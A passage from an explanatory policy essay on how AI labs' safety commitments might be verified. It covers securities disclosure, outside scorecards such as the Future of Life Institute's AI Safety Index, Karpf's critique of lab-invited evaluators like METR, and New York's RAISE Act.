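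US law gives some protection to companies that publish honest forecasts with proper warnings, but the statutory protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. When Anthropic announced in a later filing that it had met its AI research threshold, it was partly making a forecast, and courts would probably look at how clearly the company had described the uncertainty.

The larger problem is that securities law protects investors, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. If a lab secretly spent less on safety and more on better models, its share price might rise when people found out, leaving shareholders with no loss to claim. The SEC could still bring a case over a false statement without showing that the price had fallen, but it couldn't order the company to do more safety research merely because the true amount was small.

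Coverage would also be uneven. OpenAI has put off its listing, and Google DeepMind is part of a company so large that its safety budget may not matter much to investors. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to move into financial reports as soon as possible, or for regulators to require them directly. Direct regulation would reach more labs.

### Outside scorecards

People who can't inspect a lab's records can still compare its promises with what it has shown. The best-known attempt to do this is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators across eight companies, and a panel of independent experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D for its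 plans to prevent AI from escaping human control.

These grades combine facts with expert opinion, and much of the evidence comes from public documents and companies' answers to questions. A lab that explains itself well could therefore score higher than one that does more but publishes less. The institute also campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so it isn't neutral, although it uses outside graders. None of the grades measures safety compute, and the December 2025 edition predates the incidents and policy changes of 2026.

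In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on promises that companies had made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but its promise of compute for aligning superintelligence wasn't among the commitments scored. The average for securing model weights was only 17 percent, although some companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

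Scorecards carry no penalties, but journalists, job applicants and investors can use them. They work best for promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report before releasing a model. There is almost no public evidence of whether a lab has kept a pledge of chips for safety work, so a scorecard could include that pledge only if labs first published audited figures.

### Who should set the pace?

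The political scientist Dave Karpf doesn't want company leaders to design this system. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that his proposals could be good. But he argues that all of them benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause is a strong example in his favor.

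Karpf mainly objects to comparing embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept supervisors, and banks that defy them can face very large fines, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators and can ask them to leave. Karpf thinks the closer precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects an evaluator who has the same skills, sits at the next desk and earns a fifth of that to eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the lab's own backers match the salary, the evaluator depends on people who profit from the lab. He cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent or sufficiently staffed, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR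 has.

METR's conduct so far doesn't look like capture. It publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the AI research threshold, and it disclosed the extent of the redactions. But it did so while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and wanted to be seen as open, and the arrangement has not yet been tested by a finding that would force the company to delay a profitable model.

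A practical argument for letting companies begin is that governments have few people who know how to audit a frontier lab, and labs can build the logs and admit evaluators without waiting for a law. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption to start addressing safety. Dean and Larsen add that lawmakers could write a workable rule faster if companies had already tested the reporting system.

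The AI Futures Project worries that a limit on the risk each company creates would depend on judgments so subjective that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them or get them wrong. A required compute report leaves officials less discretion, because they would check a quantity instead of deciding how dangerous a company is.

Amodei and Karpf both want binding rules but disagree mostly about who should write them and how much to trust voluntary steps in the meantime. Karpf is more convincing on enforcement, because a company that can dismiss its evaluators can do so when it most needs them. Lab staff will still have to help with technical details such as how to sort jobs and compare chips, but they don't need to choose the auditor, approve its budget or decide which findings the public may see.

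New York could provide an early test of government supervision. Its RAISE Act creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.
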